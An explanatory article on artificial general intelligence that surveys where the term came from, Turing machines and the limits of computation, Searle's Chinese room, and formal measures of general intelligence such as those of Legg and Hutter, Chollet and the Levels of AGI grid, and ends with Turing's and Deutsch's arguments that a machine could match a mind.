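# Can machines have general intelligence? The dispute over artificial general intelligence and how it differs from narrow problem-solving

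## What is in dispute and where the terms come from

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can solve problems with roughly the breadth and flexibility of a human. Researchers have argued since the 1950s about whether anyone can build one, and in recent years also about whether someone already has.

Chess shows what kind of ability is at issue. In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 games to 2.5. In *NYU Mathematician Embroiled in AI Controversy Says the Machines Have Won*, Wright (2026) counts this defeat as the end of the belief that chess was too complex for machines. Today's chess programs beat every human player but can do nothing else. A club player who loses most weekends can also cook dinner, argue about politics and retrain as an electrician. The chess program is narrow AI, which performs well only on the kind of task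 its makers designed it for. The club player has generality, meaning ability that extends widely and fairly evenly over different kinds of task.

Generality and strength vary separately. Musser (2026) points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate.

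People who argue about AGI are often answering different questions. One is whether such a machine is possible in principle, meaning that nothing in logic or nature rules it out. Another is whether people can build one with the time, data and ideas available to them. A third is whether one exists now. Ben Goertzel, who was working on such machines before they were called AGI, answers yes to the first two questions and no to the third. He has long expected machines to pass the human level, which he described to Musser as "an arbitrary point", and he has spent much of his career trying to build one that does. But after using Astra, the model OpenAI released in September 2026, he said that it only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Someone else might accept that a large enough computer could in principle imitate a brain but doubt that any engineering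 project will ever achieve this.

Whether AGI exists now also depends heavily on what one means by it. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction that he has kept up to date into 2026, Wang (2007) asks what AGI is before asking whether it is possible and how to achieve it. He argues that as long as researchers have no agreed way to measure AGI, any statement that it has arrived is a personal opinion.

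### Machines, procedures and their limits

To ask whether a machine could in principle have general intelligence, we need an exact definition of a machine, and the British mathematician Alan Turing gave one in 1936. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes a Turing machine as having a finite number of internal states and an endless tape of squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. The machine scans one square at a time. A fixed table determines what it writes there, which way it moves and which state it enters next, based on its current state and the scanned symbol. For example, a machine can add one to a binary number with two rules if the units digit comes first on the tape. If it scans a 1, it writes 0 and moves right. If it scans a 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and stops. Starting from 11 (three), it leaves 001 (four, with the units digit first). Turing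 also showed that one machine, the universal machine, can do the work of any other if someone writes the other machine's table on its tape. An ordinary computer is a universal machine with limited memory.

The Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, holds that a Turing machine can calculate whatever anyone can calculate by following a mechanical procedure. "Mechanical" is a technical term here for a method that consists of a finite number of exact instructions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) explains. A clerk with enough paper and patience could follow them without insight. Nobody can strictly prove the thesis, because the everyday idea of a procedure is informal. Mathematicians accept it largely because very different attempts to make the idea precise have all picked out the same set of calculations.

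According to the encyclopedia, recent writers on the philosophy of mind often misunderstand the thesis. It is a mistake to conclude from it alone that a computer can do whatever a brain can do. That conclusion also requires computationalism, the claim that thinking is, or can be fully described as, computation. Computationalism needs its own arguments.

Some problems are beyond every Turing machine and therefore, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, beyond any computer people could ever build. The standard example is deciding, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose a program H always gave the right answer. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when run on its own text. D runs for ever if H answers "stops", and stops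 if H answers "runs for ever". When D is run on its own text, H's answer about that run is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

Therefore, no computer can meet the standard "solves all problems". Wang reports that no AGI research has ever proposed it, although critics have used it against the field. A weaker standard asks for every problem that some procedure can solve, which is still far more than any human can do. For example, a procedure can multiply numbers of any length, but a person who spent a hundred years just reading digits would get through a limited number of them, and all but finitely many multiplications involve more digits than that. Most solvable problems are in this sense beyond the reach of any person and any machine with finite memory.

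Time matters as well. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) observed in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* that if one can test mechanically whether an answer is right, one way to solve a problem is to try all possible answers in order, but that this method is inefficient. For example, a lock with 100 on-off switches has 2<sup>100</sup> settings, about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>, and a computer that tried a billion of them every second would need some 40 trillion years to try them all. Each extra switch doubles the time. A problem is intractable when it can be solved in principle but the time or data it needs grows beyond any practical limit as the problem gets larger.

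With unlimited time and memory, a very short program that tries every possible answer would solve every solvable problem whose answers can be tested, and nobody would call it intelligent. People solve only a tiny share of those problems, but they do so quickly, from limited experience, and across many kinds of task. A machine has to do the same if the standard is human intelligence.

According to Wang, this human standard is intuitive and widely accepted, though critics object that it is human-centred and considers only behaviour. Some researchers prefer "all computable problems", the standard behind AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that cannot itself be computed. Wang and Goertzel wrote in 2007 that a system should have "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience", which does not require present mastery. By that standard, a machine that knows little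 but can learn anything would qualify, while an enormous fixed store of answers would not.

A universal machine does nothing until it has a program, and for decades people wrote nearly all programs by hand. A large language model instead gets most of its abilities from data. Engineers start with a neural network, in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, set more or less at random. Given a stretch of text, the network computes a probability for each possible next token, which may be a whole word or only part of one. The training software then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The software shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats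 this over trillions of tokens.

Predicting text well requires a good deal of knowledge about the world as well as grammar, as Musser notes, even though the task looks as specific as chess. A network can hardly give "Nile" a high probability after "The river that runs through Cairo is the" unless its parameters somehow encode the geography. At this stage the model only continues text. Developers then train it on examples of instructions and good responses, on people's judgements about which of two answers is better, and on problems in mathematics or programming whose results software can check.

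### From "artificial intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence"

"Artificial intelligence" originally referred to the goal of building machines with general intelligence. In the Dartmouth proposal, dated 31 August 1955, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed that ten men study the subject for two months the following summer. They based the study on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". They wanted machines that would use language, form concepts, improve themselves and solve kinds of problems that only people could then solve.

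The conjecture is about what is possible in principle, but the proposers also expected a significant advance on at least one of these problems within the summer. They thought the main obstacle was less the speed or memory of computers than people's inability to write programs that made full use of them. They did not formally define artificial intelligence, but the roboticist Rodney Brooks remarks that others quickly took up the phrase.

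Several ambitious projects then failed. In Wang's account, most of the field turned to particular domains and special-purpose solutions during the 1970s and 1980s, partly because the original problem had proved so hard. The field kept its name, but the name came to mean something narrower. People who still wrote about the original goal, including McCarthy, tended to call it "human-level AI". Goertzel privately called it "real AI". He told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that he took his doctorate in mathematics partly because the narrow AI of computer science departments had so little to do with what interested him.

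The first known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper about arms races. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud (1997) feared that factories and armies able to run without people would make military confrontations unstable. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that are at least as complex and fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can do almost any industrial or military job that would otherwise need human intelligence. His test was whether a system could replace human brains in work such as running a mine or planning a battle. He added that it need not be "conscious".

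The phrase went largely unnoticed until others arrived at it independently. Around 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious AI projects under the working title "Real AI". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he thought this title too provocative and asked friends for alternatives, and that Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with "Artificial General Intelligence". But Peter Voss, another researcher in the group, told the interviewer Camille Morhardt that he, Goertzel and Legg settled on the name together. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

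Goertzel was not especially fond of the term "artificial general intelligence". He conceded that no real intelligence is totally general and that "intelligence" is poorly defined, but he liked the echo of the "g factor", the general ability that psychologists try to measure with IQ tests. The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for much the same idea and "narrow AI" for its opposite. But the natural opposite of "strong" is "weak", which Goertzel thought was a needlessly insulting label for existing systems, since Deep Blue, for example, was a rather strong chess player. Philosophers had also given "strong AI" another meaning.

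A research community formed around the name. About 40 people came to a first workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006. Annual conferences followed from 2008 and a journal from 2009. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that he learned at the workshop how many AI researchers had AGI ambitions, and even projects, but kept quiet for fear of damaging their reputations. He wanted the conferences to stay neutral between methods, since earlier discussions of human-level AI had tended to tie the goal to one favoured approach. Wang writes that many of these researchers saw AGI as simply the original AI, with the "G" added to distinguish it from the problem-specific work that had come to be called AI.

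The meaning of "AGI" has also changed. Wang complains that many people now treat AGI and large language models as the same thing, although the field has produced quite different designs. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that many who use the term today mean superhuman intelligence, and that others are asking whether a machine is conscious or has a soul. In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the AGI Society found that two company executives who declared in September 2026 that AGI was here had given no definition or test.

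### Why Searle's "strong AI" is a different question

General intelligence is confused with consciousness partly because of the older phrase "strong AI". In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) used it for the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things and has other mental states. He used "weak AI" for the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, to which he had no objection.

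To refute strong AI, John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes. People outside send in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to send back answers that, he stipulates, nobody could tell from a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the same program would have nothing that he lacks, so it would understand nothing either.

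A common reply was that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including its rules and scratch paper, does understand. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Some defenders then proposed that the memorised program forms a second subsystem in the same head, which understands Chinese even though the man does not. Searle found this implausible, because such a subsystem would have only rules for which symbol follows which.

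Whoever is right about that, the story stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so the argument puts no limit on the problems a program can solve. Someone could accept all of it and still hold that AGI exists, as a machine that solves what people can solve without understanding any of it. A program can also be said to understand without being general. Searle's main target was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories, such as whether a man who stormed out of a restaurant had eaten his burnt hamburger. Supporters of strong AI credited the program with understanding, although it was narrow by any standard.

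Searle accepted that machines can think, since he regarded the brain as a machine that does, but he denied that running a program is enough for thinking. Thirty years later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he stated his conclusion in terms of consciousness and intentionality, the property of being about something. His question would bear on AGI if a machine had to understand in order to handle an open range of problems, but his thought experiment assumes that conversation in Chinese, at least, doesn't require understanding.

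## How general intelligence is defined and measured

Definitions of general intelligence differ mainly in whether a machine must already be able to do the tasks in question or only be able to learn them, and in which tasks they cover. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts the best-known definitions by both criteria and distinguishes four ranges of tasks: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, and anything important that humans can do.

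Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, who both helped write the Dartmouth proposal, came to disagree about whether AI should be defined by performing tasks or by learning new ones. In 1968 Minsky defined AI as the science of making machines perform tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. McCarthy's view, in a later paraphrase, was that machines should do tasks "they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand". In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) contrasts the two views and complains that AI researchers still mostly follow Minsky, since they compare machines with people at particular tasks such as board games.

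### Reward over every possible environment

After comparing many definitions from psychology, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then tried to specify the widest possible range exactly by turning this definition into a formula.

In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and gets a reward each round if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an agent that keeps count will notice and change its guess. Nobody tells the agent the goal, so it has to work it out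 from the rewards.

The agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, meaning any rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, and Σ means adding up the results for every environment that a computer program can describe.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1.
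- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the total, which they call the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all carry the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, halving it for each extra bit in the program that describes the environment. They justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k<sup>4</sup> − 20k<sup>3</sup> + 70k<sup>2</sup> − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would be wrong on an IQ test. Because simple environments count for more, an agent that expects simple patterns does well on average.

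Suppose the only environments are a coin game, whose shortest program is 3 bits long, and chess, whose shortest program is 10 bits long. (Real programs would be far longer.) The coin game then has a weight of 1/8 and chess 1/1,024. A chess engine that earns 1 at chess and nothing at the coin game scores about 0.001. A simple learner that earns 0.6 at the coin game and nothing at chess scores 0.075, about 77 times as much. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a crude program that only keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, because that program can exploit basic regularities in almost any environment.

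AIXI, the ideal agent that no computer can run, is at the top of the scale. Legg and Hutter don't know where humans would rank, since much of the human brain specialises in handling input from human senses.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Testing an agent in many randomly generated environments could give an estimate, but Legg and Veness (2011) concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test this way is not straightforward. The weights have also drawn criticism. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the few that do not. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor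 as a reason for giving simpler ones more weight.

A more serious problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. K is therefore defined relative to a particular universal Turing machine, called the reference machine. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a fixed translation program, so changing the reference machine alters K by at most a constant. But that constant can be large enough to reverse a ranking. In the toy case, if chess took 3 bits on the reference machine and the coin game took 10, the chess engine would score 0.125 and the learner about 0.0006.

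Legg and Hutter knew this, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how large it can be. It describes an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward for ever, while any other first action leads to full reward for ever. Leike and Hutter then choose the reference machine so that this environment carries, say, 99.9% of the weight. AIXI now scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. The paper also proves that for any rule a computer can follow, including "do nothing", there is a reference machine on which that rule scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

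Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. A definition could require a short translation to and from some standard machine, but someone would still have to choose the standard. So even a measure that covers every computable task cannot rank agents until someone decides which tasks count as simple.

### Skill gained per unit of knowledge and experience

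François Chollet, a software engineer who was then at Google, thinks that researchers should make that choice openly. He measures intelligence over a stated range of tasks and recommends the range of human tasks, though he regards human intelligence as general only in a limited sense. Within that range he measures learning rather than skill, because developers can give a machine skill by writing their own knowledge into it or by supplying unlimited training data. Its performance is then weak evidence of how it would cope with other tasks. We can infer a general ability to learn when a person plays chess well, since nobody is born knowing the game, but not when a machine does.

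Chollet's definition of a system's intelligence is therefore its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account what it knew at the start, what it experienced and how much it had to generalise. In symbols, with some subscripts left out,

I = Avg<sub>T</sub> [ ω<sub>T</sub> × θ<sub>T</sub> × Σ<sub>C</sub> p<sub>C</sub> × GD / (P + E) ]

T is a task, and Avg means the average over all tasks in the scope. θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value we place on solving it. C is a course of training that brings the system to that level, and p<sub>C</sub> is the probability of that course. A system that learns the task only some of the time therefore gets partial credit.

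The other three quantities compare lengths of programs, as Kolmogorov complexity does. P, for priors, is the share of the solution that the system already contains before training. E, for experience, is the relevant new information the system receives during training, relative to the length of the solution. GD, for generalisation difficulty, runs from 0 to 1 and measures the share of the solution still missing given both the untrained system and the shortest program that handles all the training cases.

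Chollet illustrates the last of these with points on a line. Suppose a learner sees that −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but this rule fails on a new point, −0.1, whose correct label is "true". A longer program that stores the examples and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. The more the shortest rule must change to fit new cases, the higher the GD.

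For example, suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a GD of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.4, so its fraction is 0.5/(0.1 + 0.4), or 1. The second learns slowly and needs the same information several times, so its experience adds up to 1.9 and its fraction is 0.5/(0.1 + 1.9), or 0.25. By this measure, the first system is four times as intelligent as the second.

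A chess engine with hand-written rules and search methods already contains nearly the whole solution to chess before any training starts. P is therefore close to 1 and GD close to 0, so chess adds almost nothing to the engine's score. The other tasks add nothing because the engine never reaches the required skill at them. An engine that learned chess by playing millions of games would score a little higher, but if the scope contained a thousand equally valuable tasks, chess would still make up only a thousandth of the average. Chollet would also credit any intelligence to the training process, since he regards the finished player as its product, a fixed set of skills.

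*On a Measure of Intelligence* (2024), a reply in the form of a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all people ordinarily mean by the word. A retired surgeon who learns slowly but knows a great deal is still intelligent. The definition is also hard to apply, because nobody can compute these program lengths, and Chollet concedes that fully quantifying a system's prior knowledge would generally be impractical. He recommends comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge. That is hard to arrange between a person and a large language model, whose training text covers much of what people have written down. His practical substitute was ARC, a set of puzzles meant to require only the knowledge people are born with, such as that objects persist and can be counted.

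### Generality as distinct from ability

Both formulas combine breadth and strength in one number. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) measure them separately in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*.

Two systems might both average 60% on an exam covering law, medicine, programming, translation and bookkeeping, one by scoring 60% in every field and the other by scoring 100% in the first three and zero in the last two. Most people would call the first system more general. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues define an agent as fully general if it solves everything up to some level of difficulty and nothing beyond it, so they would first ask which questions each system got wrong.

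To apply this, they plot the share of questions an agent solves, ψ(h), against their difficulty, h. The area under the curve is the agent's capability, Ψ. They then calculate M, the area under the curve of h × ψ(h), which is larger when the agent succeeds on harder questions. The spread is S = √(2M − Ψ<sup>2</sup>), and generality is 1/S. A normalised version runs from −1 to 1. Suppose each field has questions spread evenly from difficulty 0 to 10.

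| System | Capability | Spread | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% in every field, fails only the hardest questions | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 60% in every field, fails at random | 6 | 4.9 | 0 |
| 100% in three fields, 0% in two | 6 | 4.9 | 0 |

The even system is fully general if it solves every question up to difficulty 6 and none above, since M is then 18 and 2 × 18 − 6<sup>2</sup> is zero. If its failures are unrelated to difficulty, M is 30 and the spread is √24, or about 4.9. The uneven system has this same M and spread because it solves three-fifths of the questions at every level of difficulty.

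So evenness across fields is neither sufficient nor necessary for generality in this sense. The uneven system would get the full score of 1 if the two fields it failed contained all the questions above difficulty 6 and the other three contained all the easier ones. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give a similar example of two agents with the same average over six tasks. One agent fails two tasks completely but is more general, because those two tasks are hard, while the other agent also misses easy questions. This sense of "generality" differs from the usual one, since neglecting a whole field counts against a system only if the field contains questions easier than others that the system can solve.

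In one experiment, 48 people and 12 programs had to complete series of letters. Two programs based on arithmetic progressions solved difficult series of that type but failed simple series of other types. These programs had high capability but were less general than most of the people. But on another test, which used simple simulated environments, basic learning programs were more general than people with a similar capability.

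How general a system appears depends on the scale used for difficulty. Difficulty can be measured by a property of the problems, such as how many items a solver has to remember, or by how many people or machines solve them. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs for classifying flowers, changing the scale changed which program ranked as the most general.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, defines a score that can be used to measure evenness across fields. It is the level that a system reaches on all but a small share of tasks. If that share is a tenth and each field counts as one task, the even system in the exam gets 60% and the uneven one gets zero. If 95% of the tasks instead come from law, medicine and programming, the uneven system gets 100% and the even one still gets 60%. The uneven system's score rises only because the distribution changed, meaning which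 kinds of cases turn up and how often. Majumdar concludes that a claim to have built AGI is undefined until someone states the tasks, their distribution, the measure of performance, and the time and other resources the machine may use.

### Comparing machines with people

Most definitions in public use compare machines with people. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and others at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", a grid that classifies systems by performance and generality. According to *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Morris and her colleagues define performance as how a system compares with humans at a given task, and generality as the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level.

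*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) gives thresholds for levels of AI performance. A Competent system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert system at the 90th, and a Virtuoso system at the 99th. A Superhuman system outperforms everyone. The level below Competent is Emerging, and the lowest is No AI. Each level has a narrow and a general version. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is Virtuoso Narrow AI, while the broad systems of 2024 were only Emerging AGI.

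To count as general on the grid, a system has to cover a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Physical ability would make it more general but is not required. The grid therefore mainly measures what a system can do across the range of human mental work, with learning as one of the required abilities. Autonomy, or how independently people let the system act, has a separate scale.

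The comparison with skilled adults makes the upper levels demanding. A Competent general system would have to match the median translator at translation, the median programmer at programming and so on for most tasks, which no single person does. A system can also be general at one level and narrow at a higher one. If it matched the median professional in most fields but reached the 99th percentile only in programming, it would be both Competent AGI and Virtuoso Narrow AI.

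*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the grid has only two degrees of breadth, and that they propose five. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a column for "broad" systems between narrow and general. The institution that wrote the framework also builds some of the systems that people want to grade, and according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the choice of tests remains tied to that institution. The paper also says that the link between percentiles and levels needs further specification.

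In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues tried to replace "most tasks" with a fixed list. They define AGI as "matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They based the list on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from the way people's scores on different mental tests rise and fall together. The list has ten equally weighted domains: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed.

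On adapted versions of human tests, OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both models did well on tasks that relied most on knowledge. Their most serious gap was in storing long-term memories, such as remembering next week what a user explains today.

Like the 60% in the five-field exam, the total is an average, so it cannot distinguish a system that is mediocre at everything from one that is excellent at half the list and very poor at the rest. One has to look at the ten separate scores to tell them apart. Tests made for people may also be less informative when given to machines. In humans, scores on different mental tests tend to go together, so a short test of memory or vocabulary reveals something about abilities it does not directly measure. The same correlations may not hold in a machine. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) argues that earlier efforts,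 including this one, do not cover the full breadth of human cognition or compare machines with people reliably enough, and proposes another list of abilities.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI more practically, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A machine meets this definition by doing the work, whether or not it can learn anything new. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed a similar standard in 2005, before OpenAI existed. He wrote that a machine with true human-level intelligence should be able to do the jobs people are paid for.

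This definition concerns something that matters to almost everyone, but it is hard to apply. Goldfeder and colleagues object that a tester would have to check an ever-growing set of tasks. What counts as valuable also changes, because employers stop paying people much for work once machines do it cheaply. And "most" could refer to the number of jobs, the hours people work or the wages they earn, which would give different answers.

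Some people have therefore proposed short lists of tasks as a substitute. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage drew up ten very different tasks and agreed to treat success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality. The AGI Society, which included their list in its September 2026 review, warned against adding up the achievements of different systems. For example, the proof that OpenAI announced for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, came from an internal model. The company used GPT-6 Astra only to formalise and check the proof, which is therefore not evidence that Astra could have found it.

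### A system that is general and narrow at once

Whether a machine counts as generally intelligent can depend on whether the definition is based on what it can do or what it can learn. Suppose a company lists 5,000 kinds of task that together make up most economically valuable work. It trains one system on all of them until the system outperforms most professionals and can work without supervision, then permanently fixes the system's parameters.

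This system is AGI by OpenAI's definition, but it has very little intelligence by Chollet's, because it learns no new skills after it is built. It is narrow AI with 5,000 specialities. If the government introduces a tax that works unlike any existing one, the system gets the returns wrong until the engineers collect examples and train a new version. A junior accountant reads the guidance, makes a few mistakes and can handle the new tax within a week.

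## The case that a machine can do whatever a mind can do

The case for general machine intelligence starts from the universal machine, a computer that can do the work of any other once it has the right program. Building a thinking machine may therefore require only the right program, not a new kind of hardware. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, used this idea to argue that a computer could one day pass for a person in conversation on any subject. He also suggested that such a program should learn most of what it knows.

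### Turing's argument and his replies to objections

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss, so he replaced it with the imitation game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to work out which is which. The questions can be about sonnets, arithmetic or anything else, so an interrogator can soon expose a program that knows only one subject. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, stresses that Turing offered success in the game as a criterion for thinking, not a definition of it. Turing allowed that a machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it would lose.

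Turing expected that by about 2000 a computer with a memory of 10<sup>9</sup> bits (125 megabytes) would play the imitation game so well that, after five minutes of questions, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling correctly which player was the machine. Large language models reached that standard in 2025.

Turing's main argument concerns what he called discrete-state machines, which jump between definite states. His example is a wheel that clicks round to the next of three positions every second unless a lever stops it, and lights a lamp in one of them. A small table can describe this machine completely by giving the next position for each combination of wheel and lever positions. A computer that stores the table can work out when the lamp will light, and with a different table it can imitate a different machine. So if any discrete-state machine could play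 the imitation game well, an ordinary computer with enough memory and speed and a suitable program could too.

Turing conceded that the nervous system is not a discrete-state machine, since a tiny change in one nerve impulse can have large effects, but argued that a computer only has to give the right sort of answer. If an interrogator asks an analogue calculating machine, which works with continuous quantities, for the value of π, a digital computer cannot predict the machine's exact reply. But it can choose between 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and the interrogator will find it very hard to tell the two apart. In the same way, a computer could talk like a person without predicting what any particular person would say next.

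Turing spent nearly half of "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" on objections. Some critics granted that machines could do many things but insisted that none would ever, for example, learn from experience, have a sense of humour or enjoy strawberries and cream. He thought they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which each did one job and were useless for even a slightly different one. According to Turing, machines lacked variety in their behaviour because they lacked memory, and until recently even a thousand digits of storage had been rare. He also rejected the claim that machines cannot make mistakes. A computer with no mechanical fault can still print "0 = 1" or draw a false conclusion from examples.

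These replies weaken a reason for doubt, but they don't show that a machine with more memory would have a sense of humour.

Ada Lovelace had raised another objection in 1843. She wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's unfinished mechanical computer, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. Turing pointed out that the Engine was a universal machine, so if any discrete-state machine can originate something, the Engine could have too, given enough memory and speed. He added that machines often surprised him, because nobody sees at once everything that follows from a set of facts and rules. He expected critics to answer that such surprises reflect no credit on the machine. His better reply is that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", so the machine may do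 things nobody knew how to order it to do.

Turing proved in 1936 that every computer must fail on some questions about computers, and some people concluded that minds are superior because they have no such limit. Turing replied that nobody had proved that minds lack this limit. Finding a question that one machine gets wrong also does not show that a person is superior to every machine, since another machine may be cleverer.

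Others argued that people cannot be machines because no set of rules covers everything a person should do. A driver stops at a red light and goes at a green one, but a fault might make both show at once. Turing agreed that nobody could write a complete set of rules, but he replied that a person's body might still obey complete laws of nature that nobody has discovered. To show how hard such laws can be to find, he described a short program he had written for the computer at Manchester, which answered any sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to predict from its answers what it would do with a new number.

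Turing produced about a thousand digits of program a day. He calculated that at this rate about sixty people would need fifty years to write a program of 10<sup>9</sup> digits for the imitation game, if they never had to throw anything away. He proposed instead to write a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". An experimenter would build one child machine, see how well it learned, change it and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution but expected it to be faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a remedy.

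The teacher could use rewards and punishments, but each conveys little information. Suppose a pupil has to learn a 100-word poem in which each word could be any of 1,000, and the teacher can only answer yes or no. The pupil needs about ten answers for each word, or about 1,000 in all. Turing concluded that the machine must also be able to take instructions in some language. Developers of large language models also rely on learning, but they use far more text than any child could read.

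Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature". He thought the only really satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and trying the experiment.

### The argument from physics

A more direct argument starts from the brain:

1. A human brain is a finite physical system.
2. A universal computer with enough memory and time can simulate any finite physical system, so that the same inputs lead to the same outputs.
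3. A universal computer could therefore simulate a human brain and solve the problems that the brain solves.
4. So nothing in principle rules out a machine with general intelligence.

The claim about simulation goes beyond the Church–Turing thesis, which concerns what people can calculate by following a procedure. In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, the physicist Deutsch (1985) stated it as a separate principle of physics, now called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. It holds that a universal computer "operating by finite means" can perfectly simulate every possible finite physical system. "Finite means" requires, among other things, that only a finite part of the computer changes at each step, according to a rule that someone could write down in full. A simulation is perfect if no experiment on the inputs and outputs could distinguish it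 from the original, even statistically.

Deutsch pointed out that an ordinary Turing machine would fail this test if classical physics were true. A voltage, for example, could then take any value in a continuous range, and there are more such values than a Turing machine has finite inputs, so the machine could only approximate a classical system. He therefore described a universal quantum computer and argued that, as far as anyone knew, it could perfectly simulate every real finite system. It could do some tasks faster than a Turing machine, but it could calculate only the functions of whole numbers that a Turing machine can. So if Deutsch is right, quantum effects in the brain would not let people calculate any others.

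Ordinary computers may also be good enough to simulate a brain. People still think sensibly after a cup of coffee or with a slight fever, so a useful simulation presumably doesn't have to reproduce every detail of the brain's chemistry.

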